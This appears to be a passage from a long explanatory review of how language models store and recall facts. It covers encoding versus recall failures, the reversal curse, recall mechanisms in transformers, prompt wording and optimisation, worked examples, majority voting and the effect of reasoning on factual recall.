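Calderon and colleagues look for stored facts with the kind of passage test that revealed fact C. The test recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared during pretraining. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, lists three founding members, and stops just before naming the bassist, Bobby Paterson. In one task, the model continues the passage. In the other, it is given the same passage and then answers a direct question about the bassist.

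The model answers each question eight times. A fact counts as encoded if most of the clearly gradable answers are correct on at least one of the two passage tasks. It counts as known if it meets the same standard on all four ordinary questions, here two about the bassist and two about the band he helped to form. One success is enough for encoding because it is evidence that the fact is somewhere in the parameters, whereas a model that knows a fact should be able to recall it when the wording or direction of the question changes. The researchers test encoding without reasoning, so the model cannot work out the answer from other facts, and test knowledge both with and without reasoning.

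This gives five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but does not know it, even with reasoning.
- Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without reasoning.
- Recall with reasoning: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with reasoning.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails both passage tasks but knows the fact with reasoning, perhaps by deduction or a good guess.

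The researchers applied the scheme to 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and collected about 4.5 million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, and the number after the name is the size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Inference without encoding |
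|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning, and 11–12% even with it. On this evidence, very few of their errors on such facts come from missing knowledge.

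A fact can count as a recall failure even if the model sometimes states it, because partly known facts and facts missed on a single reversed question can also fail the test for knowledge. In the larger models, 40–50% of the facts not known failed only on the reversed questions. The 26–34% therefore includes partly known facts, facts that the models recall in only one direction, and facts that they never produce. The study doesn't separate these groups, and eight samples would be too few to do it well.

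From the 1-billion- to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to about 32%. Calderon and colleagues' figures suggest that access to encoded facts also improved, although they conclude that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its access. The 1B model directly recalled only about 6% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 24% for the 4B model, 37% for the 12B and 47% for the 27B. Recall failures grew as a share of all facts because the larger models had encoded many more facts to recall.

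### Rare facts, reversed questions and reasoning

The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Retrieval was therefore the larger problem for this model, although earlier work had usually treated errors on rare facts as a limit on what models can store. The smaller Gemma models had a substantial storage gap as well as a retrieval gap.

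Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the direction of the source text, and 74% in the opposite direction. But when the models were given four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer to the reversed question. Earlier researchers called this weakness the reversal curse and often took it to mean that a model learns "A is B" without learning "B is A".

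That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because choosing from a list is easier than recall for reasons unrelated to direction. The answer to a reversed question is often the title of the Wikipedia page, so it may be more familiar than the answer to the direct question. The researchers found that the pattern held within each type of answer, such as people or places, but answers of the same type can still differ greatly in fame.

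With reasoning, models trained to reason knew 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. The Gemma models were not trained to reason. When prompted to reason step by step, they were more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to answer correctly almost every time.

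The dependence on encoding suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model reach a fact it already holds, though facts that fail the passage test may be harder in every respect. The strongest models also leave very few unencoded facts for comparison. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40 of the 2,150 facts.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

The passages have a median length of about 100 words, which leaves room for many clues to the answer. A reader who had never heard of a company could still guess that it is in South Africa after reading that it is based in Johannesburg. If the passages often contain clues this strong, the passage tasks measure educated guessing as well as storage.

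The researchers tried to prevent this when they selected the facts. They instructed a language model to reject any answer that the passage made easy to guess, and gave the Johannesburg case as one example. Further suitability checks kept only about 36% of the candidates. But a model that has already learned an answer may misjudge how easily others could guess it.

Two results make guessing a less likely explanation. Gemma 3 1B read the same passages and passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so the passages did not make most answers obvious. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the required share of correct answers rose from 0.5 to 0.99, which rules out scattered guesses that happen to be right five times out of eight. Neither result rules out confident guesses by a large model that knows a lot about related subjects. Passages about events after a model's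 training data ended would be a more direct control, because the model could only complete them correctly by guessing.

The test can also miss stored facts. A model might have learned a fact from a different text, or it might continue the passage sensibly without mentioning the fact. With reasoning, GPT-5-mini knew 3.2% of the facts despite having failed both passage tasks, and some of these may already have been in its parameters. Encoding failure is the nearest the study comes to identifying missing facts, but failing both tasks doesn't prove that a fact is absent.

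The main limit on generalising the 95–98% figure is that the facts come from Wikipedia. They come from the opening summaries of pages, and each was kept only if it passed a check against web search results. Even the least-viewed pages describe subjects that somebody thought worth an encyclopedia article, and developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data. The figure is weak evidence about facts that appear only in one local newspaper or a parish register, such as the name of a village's first postmaster, and a large model may well not store those at all.

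## Why can a model state a fact in reply to one question and not another?

A model may hold a fact in its parameters and still state it in reply to one question but not another, because recall takes several steps and the wording of the question affects some of them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two models the same invented capitals from the same sentences. When prompted in the style of a list, one model named the right capital 97.7% of the time and the other never did. The models differed only in the forms of request they had seen before they learned the capitals.

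### How a model recalls a fact

Most language models are transformers. A transformer computes a hidden state for every token in the prompt and updates these states through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the state at each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the final state at the last position.

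Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a model arrives at "Apple" in three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about Beats Music to the hidden state at the last token of its name. This is called enrichment, and it brings in many attributes of the company, whichever one the prompt asks for.
2. Attention carries information about the requested relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt.
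3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position uses the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the enriched state.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues identified these steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) by disabling parts of the computation. When they stopped the last position from reading the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45% and had the largest effect in earlier layers, which is why the sequence places the relation before extraction.

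They also translated the subject's hidden state into the 50 tokens it most strongly suggested. Nearly half of these were words related to the subject, but switching off the early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%. The right answer was usually in the enriched state, but it ranked only about 1,000th on average before attention extracted it.

Geva and colleagues studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and only prompts that the models completed correctly. Other models may divide recall differently between attention and MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than MLPs did in models based on Qwen, a family of open models. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that in small transformers trained on artificial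 facts, an MLP selected the requested attribute from a set already present in the subject's initial representation. The three-step account still underlies current research, although *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) notes that later work has found several mechanisms whose contributions are added together.

### Where recall can fail

A model can get a fact wrong because enrichment fails, so the right answer never enters the subject's hidden state in usable form, or because extraction fails, so the answer is there but the model picks something else. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sorted the errors of three models into these two kinds. It counted an error as an extraction failure if the right answer ranked among the top 1% of tokens in the MLP output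 at the subject's name in at least one layer. By this rule, extraction failures made up 78% of errors for Llama-2, 70% for Pythia and 33% for GPT-J.

These shares probably overstate how often the fact was stored. The top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and the model could rank the right country among them from a person's name alone. An enrichment failure also doesn't prove that the fact is missing.

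Competition between answers can also cause extraction to fail. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) that raise the probability of answers typical of the relation, whatever the subject. On a question about a birthplace, such heads would make many towns more likely at once. Yu and colleagues found that in extraction failures the model often associated the subject more strongly with its wrong answer than with the right one. Fact B may be an example, if the model associates the footballer more strongly with the larger town nearby.

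### Same facts, different forms of request

When a model fails on one wording, it may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may have learned the fact well but not learned to retrieve it from that wording. Ordinary training makes these explanations hard to separate because a model learns a fact together with the form of the sentence that states it. Jang and colleagues separated them by training in two stages.

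Their main experiments used Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, the statement-only model trained on 1,000 of the pairs, written as sentences such as "The capital of A is B." The five-form model trained on the same pairs written as statements, questions with answers, short dialogues, commands ("Name the capital of A: B.") and labels ("Capital of A: B."). Both models trained on the same amount of text.

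In the second stage, both models were trained identically on the other 1,000 pairs, all written as statements. Each pair appeared about eleven times. The researchers tested 300 of these new facts with eight prompts, using greedy decoding, and repeated the whole procedure with eight random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
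|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Weak learning doesn't explain the gap. Both models completed the training sentence almost perfectly, with no detectable difference in the probability they gave the right capital. The statement-only model still scored 0.0% on the list form after four times as much second-stage training.

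The last few words of the prompt mattered most. Changing the ending of the list form from a colon to "is" raised the statement-only model's accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made little difference.

The five-form model succeeded on the list form, "- Capital of X:", which neither training stage used. However, the first stage used "Capital of A:", which differs only by the dash and the name. The model improved much less on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the first-stage forms. It had therefore learned to retrieve new facts mainly through requests close to those it had been trained on.

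The result held for other relations and models. When Pythia-410M learned capitals, currencies, populations, founders and birth years together, the five-form version scored 97–99% on the list form for every relation. The statement-only version scored 34% on birth years and below 4% on the rest. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60% on the list form for capitals even without the extra forms, so some models gain more of this skill from pretraining.

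### Switching retrieval on and off

Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the hidden state just before the answer, which they call the context state. In the three-step account, this position receives the relation and extracts the answer. A model can therefore have a fact available at the subject's name but fail to retrieve it at the context state.

When the statement-only model was given the list prompt, replacing its context state with the one from "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. A random state of the same size had no such effect, and neither did replacing the state at the country's name. The opposite swap, from the list form into the statement, lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. None of these swaps changed the model's parameters.

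A replacement state from a prompt about another country restored 95.1% accuracy, and one from a prompt about currencies restored 94.6%. The currency result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model in this experiment had learned only one fact about each country. It had no currency to give by mistake, so the test could not show whether the replacement state would have made it answer with the wrong attribute.

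Some of the effect comes from the final token. In the earliest layers, replacing the context state is much like replacing the colon with "is". At the fourth layer, even a state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4% accuracy. By the sixth, it restored only about 2%, while states from prompts that named a country still restored 70–78%. So in the later layers, the useful states contained information beyond the word "is".

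The earlier training transferred in a similar way. When the first stage used currencies instead of capitals, the model later averaged 94.4% on the list form and "The capital of X:". When the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, the model still averaged 68.1%, compared with 1.2% after statements alone. These wrong answers could not have taught the model the new capitals, but they did teach it how to respond to the form of the request. Correct answers about unrelated capitals led to a higher average, 98.5%, but that training also used more forms, so the difference doesn't show how much correctness contributed.

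The context state during learning also affects which later requests can retrieve a fact. In another experiment, the researchers kept the second-stage sentences unchanged but shifted the state before each capital towards the states that other request forms produce, then stopped the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after random shifts.

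All of this evidence comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of it involves invented facts that the models learned in a few uniform sentences. Real facts often appear in pretraining data in many wordings, which would probably make the gaps smaller. The tests also used only greedy decoding, so repeated sampling might have produced some of the capitals that the statement-only model missed.

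### Facts that a model memorises but cannot extract

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed that a model can memorise a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

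With one biography per person, the fine-tuned model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, although it could reproduce the biographies almost word for word. With five biographies per person, in different wordings and sentence orders, it answered 96.6% correctly.

After a model was trained on one biography per person, a probe could predict a person's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had tied the employer to the preceding facts in the biography instead of to the person's name, so a question that gives only the name leaves out the cues the model needs. After training on varied biographies of each person, the probe could predict nearly all six facts right after the name.

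This failure happens at a different step from the failure in Jang and colleagues' experiment. The single-biography model could not retrieve the fact from the subject's name, so changing the end of the question probably would not help. The model's failure to state Fact C, except when it continues an encyclopedia article, looks more like this kind of failure.

Training a model on varied text about some people also helped it answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the pretraining data, and kept one biography for each of the original people. After fine-tuning only on questions about the celebrities, the model's accuracy on questions about the original people was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% when the celebrities were absent from pretraining. The celebrities' biographies had a similar format to the original people's, and general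 text from Wikipedia and books did not have the same effect. Whether a model can state one set of facts can therefore depend on how it learned another, provided that the texts are alike.

### The reversal curse

The direction of a question can matter even more than its form. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the facts began with the name instead, and the model was given only the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one, so extra sampling would have produced it no more often than chance.

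Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The researchers counted the reversed question as answered if any of ten attempts was right, so two-thirds of these facts were outside GPT-4's potential knowledge boundary for that question, if the boundary is defined by ten samples. Some of the failures may have been refusals to discuss private individuals, but base models, which had not been trained to refuse, showed the same gap.

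The likely cause is that models learn from left to right. A sentence of the form "A is B" directly trains a model to predict B after A, but not A after B (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training on reversed text with names left intact.

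Training that helps a model answer reversed questions may store a second fact instead of improving access to the first. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each training sentence and had models fill them in, which let the models answer many reversed questions. When they never hid the entity that the reversed question asked for, accuracy fell to zero. The models' internal representations of the two directions also looked like separate entries. The largest current models have probably seen many facts in both orders, and Calderon and colleagues inferred from multiple-choice tests that these models usually store both directions.

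### What post-training leaves in place

Du and colleagues found that post-training leaves facts stored in the same places. They tested this by having models judge simple statements as true or false. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from "The city of Paris is in France". The replacements that pushed the model's answer towards "true" showed which layers and tokens carried the fact.

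For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from the base model correlated at 0.98 or higher with those from its fine-tuned and fully post-trained versions. Hidden states from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but hidden states from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise found that post-training left the parts of this model that retrieve answers essentially unchanged but strengthened the parts that carry a user's stated opinion.

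The maps average over many statements, so they can't show that every fact survived. They also come from true-or-false judgements, which are easier than recall. A model's answers can change even if its stored knowledge does not. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026), a base model scored 0.68 on a task of listing every correct answer, while its instruction-tuned version scored 0.57.

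Jang and colleagues' experiment is the clearest case of a fact crossing the essential boundary only because access to it changed. Suppose we test the wordings "The capital of X is", "The capital of X:" and the list form. The five-form model then passes the greedy test under every wording for nearly all the new capitals, and the statement-only model does so for almost none, although both had the same training on those capitals. The result depends on the choice of wordings, since adding "X's capital is" would put most of the capitals outside the boundary for both models.

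A little training on other facts in varied forms can produce much of this change. In another test, the researchers gave the statement-only model some of the new capitals in all five forms and the rest only as statements. When 5% of the capitals appeared in all five forms, accuracy on the list form rose from 0.0% to 38.1% for the capitals that appeared only as statements. At 20%, it reached 74.4%.

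## Can wording and examples in the prompt make a partly known fact reliable?

A better prompt can make a model state a partly known fact correctly, but the effect lasts only while that prompt is in use. Some prompts raise accuracy without improving recall, because they reveal the answer or make it easier to guess.

A prompt can supply the fact, show the expected form of the answer, or cue the model to recall a fact it has stored. If the prompt includes the footballer's biography above the question about fact B, the model can copy the birthplace from it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the fact is stored in the model's parameters. Only the other two uses of a prompt are relevant to the knowledge boundaries.

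*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT, an early model that fills in a missing word, with and without a retrieved paragraph about the subject. Adding a paragraph that contained the answer raised accuracy from 34.8% to 64.1%, while adding one that didn't lowered it slightly, from 25.4% to 23.3%. A prompt can also supply a fact without stating it. When the answer was blanked out of the paragraphs, about half of the overall gain remained, mostly on questions where BERT could work out the blanked word from the surrounding text.

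### Searching for better wording

The early work on wording used LAMA, a benchmark from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) that turns facts into sentences with a missing word. It has one hand-written template for each relation, such as place of birth. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) looked for better templates by collecting the words that connect subjects and answers in Wikipedia sentences, and by paraphrasing templates through translation into German and back. It then tested the candidates on a separate set of facts.

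On the smaller version of BERT, the hand-written templates scored 31.1%. The best single template for each relation raised the score to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 39.6%. Small edits sometimes made a large difference, as when changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for sports positions added 23 percentage points.

The score rose from 39.6% to 52.6% when a fact counted as correct if any template worked, because different facts needed different templates. This makes wording hard to use as a remedy, since someone who doesn't already have the answer cannot tell which template to trust.

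### Does a better prompt give the answer away?

Some of these gains may come from guessing. Cao and colleagues found that the best templates often steered BERT towards the most common answers in the LAMA benchmark. For questions about where people had worked, the template "was born in" scored 40%, while "used to work in" scored 11%. They also built a second dataset in which every answer was equally common. BERT's answers were distributed in much the same way on both datasets, but its accuracy with the hand-written templates was 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on the new one.

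Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested this objection more directly by optimising prompts for a network with random parameters, which could not have stored any facts. The network still gave some correct answers, mostly because the prompts made it give the most common answer for the relation.

They then divided LAMA into easy facts, which simple models could predict from the facts used to optimise the prompts, and hard facts, which those models could not. For example, a simple model can learn that BMW makes cars with "BMW" in their names. AutoPrompt searches for any string of tokens that works, readable or not. OptiPrompt, Zhong and colleagues' own method, adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt without requiring them to match real words. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

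| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined and paraphrased (Jiang and colleagues) | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained nearly 27 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its gain probably had little to do with recall. One of its prompts made BERT answer "bishop" for every person whose position it asked about. OptiPrompt's 8.7-point gain on the hard facts is better evidence that some stored facts needed a different cue, though some of those answers may also have been guessable from patterns the simple models missed.

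### Optimising a prompt for one fact

Yin and colleagues tried to find the best prompt for each fact without changing what the prompt asks. Their method, projected gradient descent with constraints (PGDC), works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary question and convert each token into its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
2. Compute a loss, Φ(X) = L(X, A) + λ₁R(X, Q) + λ₂δ(X), for the current prompt X.
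3. Shift the embeddings slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving the model's parameters alone.
4. Whenever an embedding comes close enough to that of a real token, replace it with that token.
5. Repeat from step 2. With LLaMA2, most successful searches took no more than 15 rounds.

L is small when the model gives the correct answer A a high probability anywhere in its output. R measures how far the model's internal representation of the prompt has moved from that of the original question Q, so it discourages changes of meaning. δ measures how far the embeddings are from real tokens. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much R and δ count.

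With LLaMA2, PGDC found a successful prompt for 71% of the facts in one dataset, while at least one of the supplied phrasings worked for 55%. In another dataset, the figures were 70% and 50%. Adding worked examples to the supplied phrasings raised their combined success rate to 67% in the first dataset but made almost no difference in the second.

To check whether PGDC's prompts were supplying the answers, Yin and colleagues tested it on invented facts. LLaMA2 gave the false answer 3.4% of the time with PGDC, compared with 3.3% with ordinary phrasings and 88% with AutoPrompt. Human judges found that 83% of PGDC's optimised prompts for LLaMA2 kept the original meaning.

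This is good evidence that PGDC cannot make a model give arbitrary answers, but its prompts could still contain hints. One of the paper's successful examples changes "Isatis tinctoria is a source of" to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye", where the answer is indigo. The new wording narrows the choice to a handful of dyes. A hint like this could help a model guess a true answer that was already plausible without being enough to make it produce a false one, so the test with invented facts would not detect the hint.

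PGDC also needs the correct answer to compute L. It is useful for measuring the outer boundary because it can show that a successful wording exists, but it can't help someone who doesn't already know the answer.

### What worked examples change

Worked examples are easier to use because they can come from other facts. Cao and colleagues put ten worked examples before each LAMA question, and BERT's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. Almost 12% of the answers changed from wrong to right, and 6% from right to wrong.

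The examples mostly taught BERT what type of answer to give. For instance, they made it more likely to name a country when the question was about citizenship. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up in 33% of cases, moved down in 31% and stayed in place in the rest, which is about what random changes would produce. This kind of help would not work for fact B, because the model already answers with a town and has trouble choosing between two of them.

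Later models seem to benefit more from examples. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gave models no question, only a list of matching pairs such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". To continue the list correctly, the model must infer that the numbers are birth years and then recall Einstein's. With 50 examples, four open models answered 61% of the test facts correctly on average, compared with 45% for human-written prompts and 32% for prompts mined from text.

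Much of this advantage came from the form of the answer. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of 100 possible answers, which removes most problems of format, the scores were 78% for the example lists and 71% for the human-written prompts. The remaining seven-point gap suggests that the lists also conveyed the question better. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that a model may retrieve a fact when asked one way and miss it when asked another.

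Wu, Khan and colleagues also changed 40 of the 200 pairs in a list of Nobel laureates and their birth years. Replacing the pairs with made-up people and years hardly affected the probability that Mistral-7B gave to the correct birth years of nearby laureates, but giving real laureates the wrong years lowered it considerably. Apparently, unfamiliar examples do little harm, while examples that contradict a model's knowledge make the pattern harder to follow.

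### Should the examples be facts the model knows?

Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, chose examples by how well the model could answer them. They tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on questions with several correct answers, using five examples at a time. The model could give all the answers to "known" examples, about half the answers to "half-known" ones, and none of the answers to "unknown" ones. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which are lower when a model gives wrong answers or leaves out correct ones.

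| Dataset and model | Unknown | Half-known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 2 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| QAMPARI, Llama 2 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-3.5 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| QUEST, Llama 2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| QUEST, GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

Half-known examples did best in every row of the table, but never by more than 0.6 points over the next best column. According to the paper's abstract, unknown examples reduce performance, perhaps because they encourage the model to make things up. The table provides little support for this, since unknown examples beat known ones in two of the six rows.

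In another experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the example questions the same but varied which one correct answer they showed for each. Llama 2 did better when it gave that answer a higher probability, as with a famous president instead of an obscure one. Familiar examples may therefore help a little, but an average score can't show whether they made partly known facts reliable or only changed which facts the model got right.

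Neither study covers the strongest current models, which may need less help with the form of an answer. Those models still know many facts that a good cue could help them recall. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failures of recall. The choice of examples can also determine whether a model gets a single fact right, as it did for the questions Gekhman and colleagues classed as MaybeKnown.

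### When the rest of the prompt gets in the way

A model can also get a fact wrong when asked for it along with others, even if it gets the fact right when asked for it alone. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) wrote five questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics. They asked 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the questions both one at a time and combined into a single long query. The models included versions of Qwen-3 and Gemma 3, and all used greedy decoding.

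All but the two weakest models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. In the long queries, average accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

The difference between short and long queries is convincing because the questions were the same. The fall from 51% to 30% is harder to interpret, since it compares different questions. A language model wrote the questions from the articles and may have tended to start with the most basic facts about a topic.

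Correct answers also came in runs. After four correct answers in a row, a model got the next one right 57% of the time, compared with only 24% after three wrong ones. Ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, in which each success or error makes another more likely. But a model that has just answered four questions about a topic correctly probably knows that topic well, so the runs would appear even if earlier answers did not influence later ones.

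Even when a model correctly answers every separate question about a fact within the essential boundary, it can get that fact wrong in a longer answer. Splitting a long query into single questions is a simple way to avoid some of these errors.

### Why majority voting fails

Sampling many answers and keeping the most common one also requires no retraining, but it doesn't work for a fact like B. Suppose the right town has a probability of 9%, the larger town nearby has 40%, and many other answers share the rest. In 128 samples, the right town would appear about 12 times and the larger town about 51 times, so this method would choose the larger town.

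When the answer is chosen by vote, more samples make the wrong result more certain. A single draw returns the right town 9% of the time. With 16 draws, the right town gets more votes than the larger one less than 2% of the time, and with 128 draws, less than one time in a million. Yet the chance that the right town appears at least once in 128 draws is over 99.99%, so repeated sampling puts the fact well inside the potential boundary.

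Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one but greedy decoding misses it. For example, a model might give "St Albans" 25% of the time, "Saint Albans" 20% and a wrong town 40%. Greedy decoding would probably return the wrong town, but a vote that counts the two spellings together would return the right one.

Voting also cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. In *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Fang and Tang (2025) had seven models answer each of 3,000 questions seven times, once by greedy decoding and six times by sampling. For 6–12% of the questions, depending on the model, the greedy answer was wrong but at least one sample was right. For another 6–13%, the model gave essentially the same wrong answer every time. GPT-3.5, the most accurate of the seven, made these consistent errors on 12% of the questions, compared with 7% for the least accurate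 model.

### What remains after the prompt

A prompt changes the model's hidden states while it produces one response, but it doesn't change the parameters. If a set of worked examples raised the chance of a right answer for fact B from 9% to 70%, the chance would return to 9% when someone asked the question without them. Fact B would still be outside the essential boundary, which requires correct answers across ordinary wordings.

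A developer can add the same instructions and examples to every question, which may improve the answers users get. But the developer has to choose them for their average effect, and examples that correct some answers can make others wrong, as they did for BERT. Users will also still phrase their questions in different ways. By contrast, Jang and colleagues trained the model on varied requests, which changed its parameters, so the benefit did not depend on adding anything to the prompt.

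## Does reasoning before the answer help a model recall simple facts?

Most models tested answer more simple factual questions correctly when they write out their reasoning first, even though their parameters stay the same. This is puzzling because recalling a single fact requires no deduction. In arithmetic, the written reasoning contains partial results that lead to the answer, but a model can't deduce a footballer's birthplace from other facts about him.

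### More correct answers at every sampling budget

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model draws on the same stored facts in both modes. The researchers asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from the four EntityQuestions relations that are hard to guess, and sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode.

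Reasoning raised pass@k at every k, for every model and both question sets, and the gain often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

Comparing pass@k with and without reasoning at large k helps to show which facts reasoning affects. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a right answer for fact B from 9% to 50%. That is a large gain on a single draw, but 100 draws would almost certainly include the right answer with or without reasoning, so the gap would nearly disappear at k = 100. Reasoning would only have made a reachable answer more likely. Now suppose reasoning raises the chance of a right answer for another fact from 1 in 10,000 to 5%. The gain on one draw is small, but pass@100 rises from about 1% to 99%. A gap that persists at large k therefore suggests that reasoning has widened the potential boundary.

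This conclusion applies to a budget of 100 samples. A larger budget might have found some of these facts without reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason gave a higher share of correct answers to the same question with reasoning on. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning raises pass@k by making answers more varied and so producing more lucky guesses, because extra variety alone would not explain the higher share.

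The gains also do not seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and the rest did not benefit more from reasoning, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found similar gains. Reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 24.6% to 30.7% on Natural Questions. They switched reasoning off by forcing the model to leave its reasoning block empty, a format that may be unfamiliar to the model and so could account for part of the gap. Adding "think step-by-step" raised accuracy by a further 0.8 points on average across four models, but lowered it on mathematics for three of the four. Ma and Hewitt conclude that, by default, models don't reason about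 facts as well as they could.

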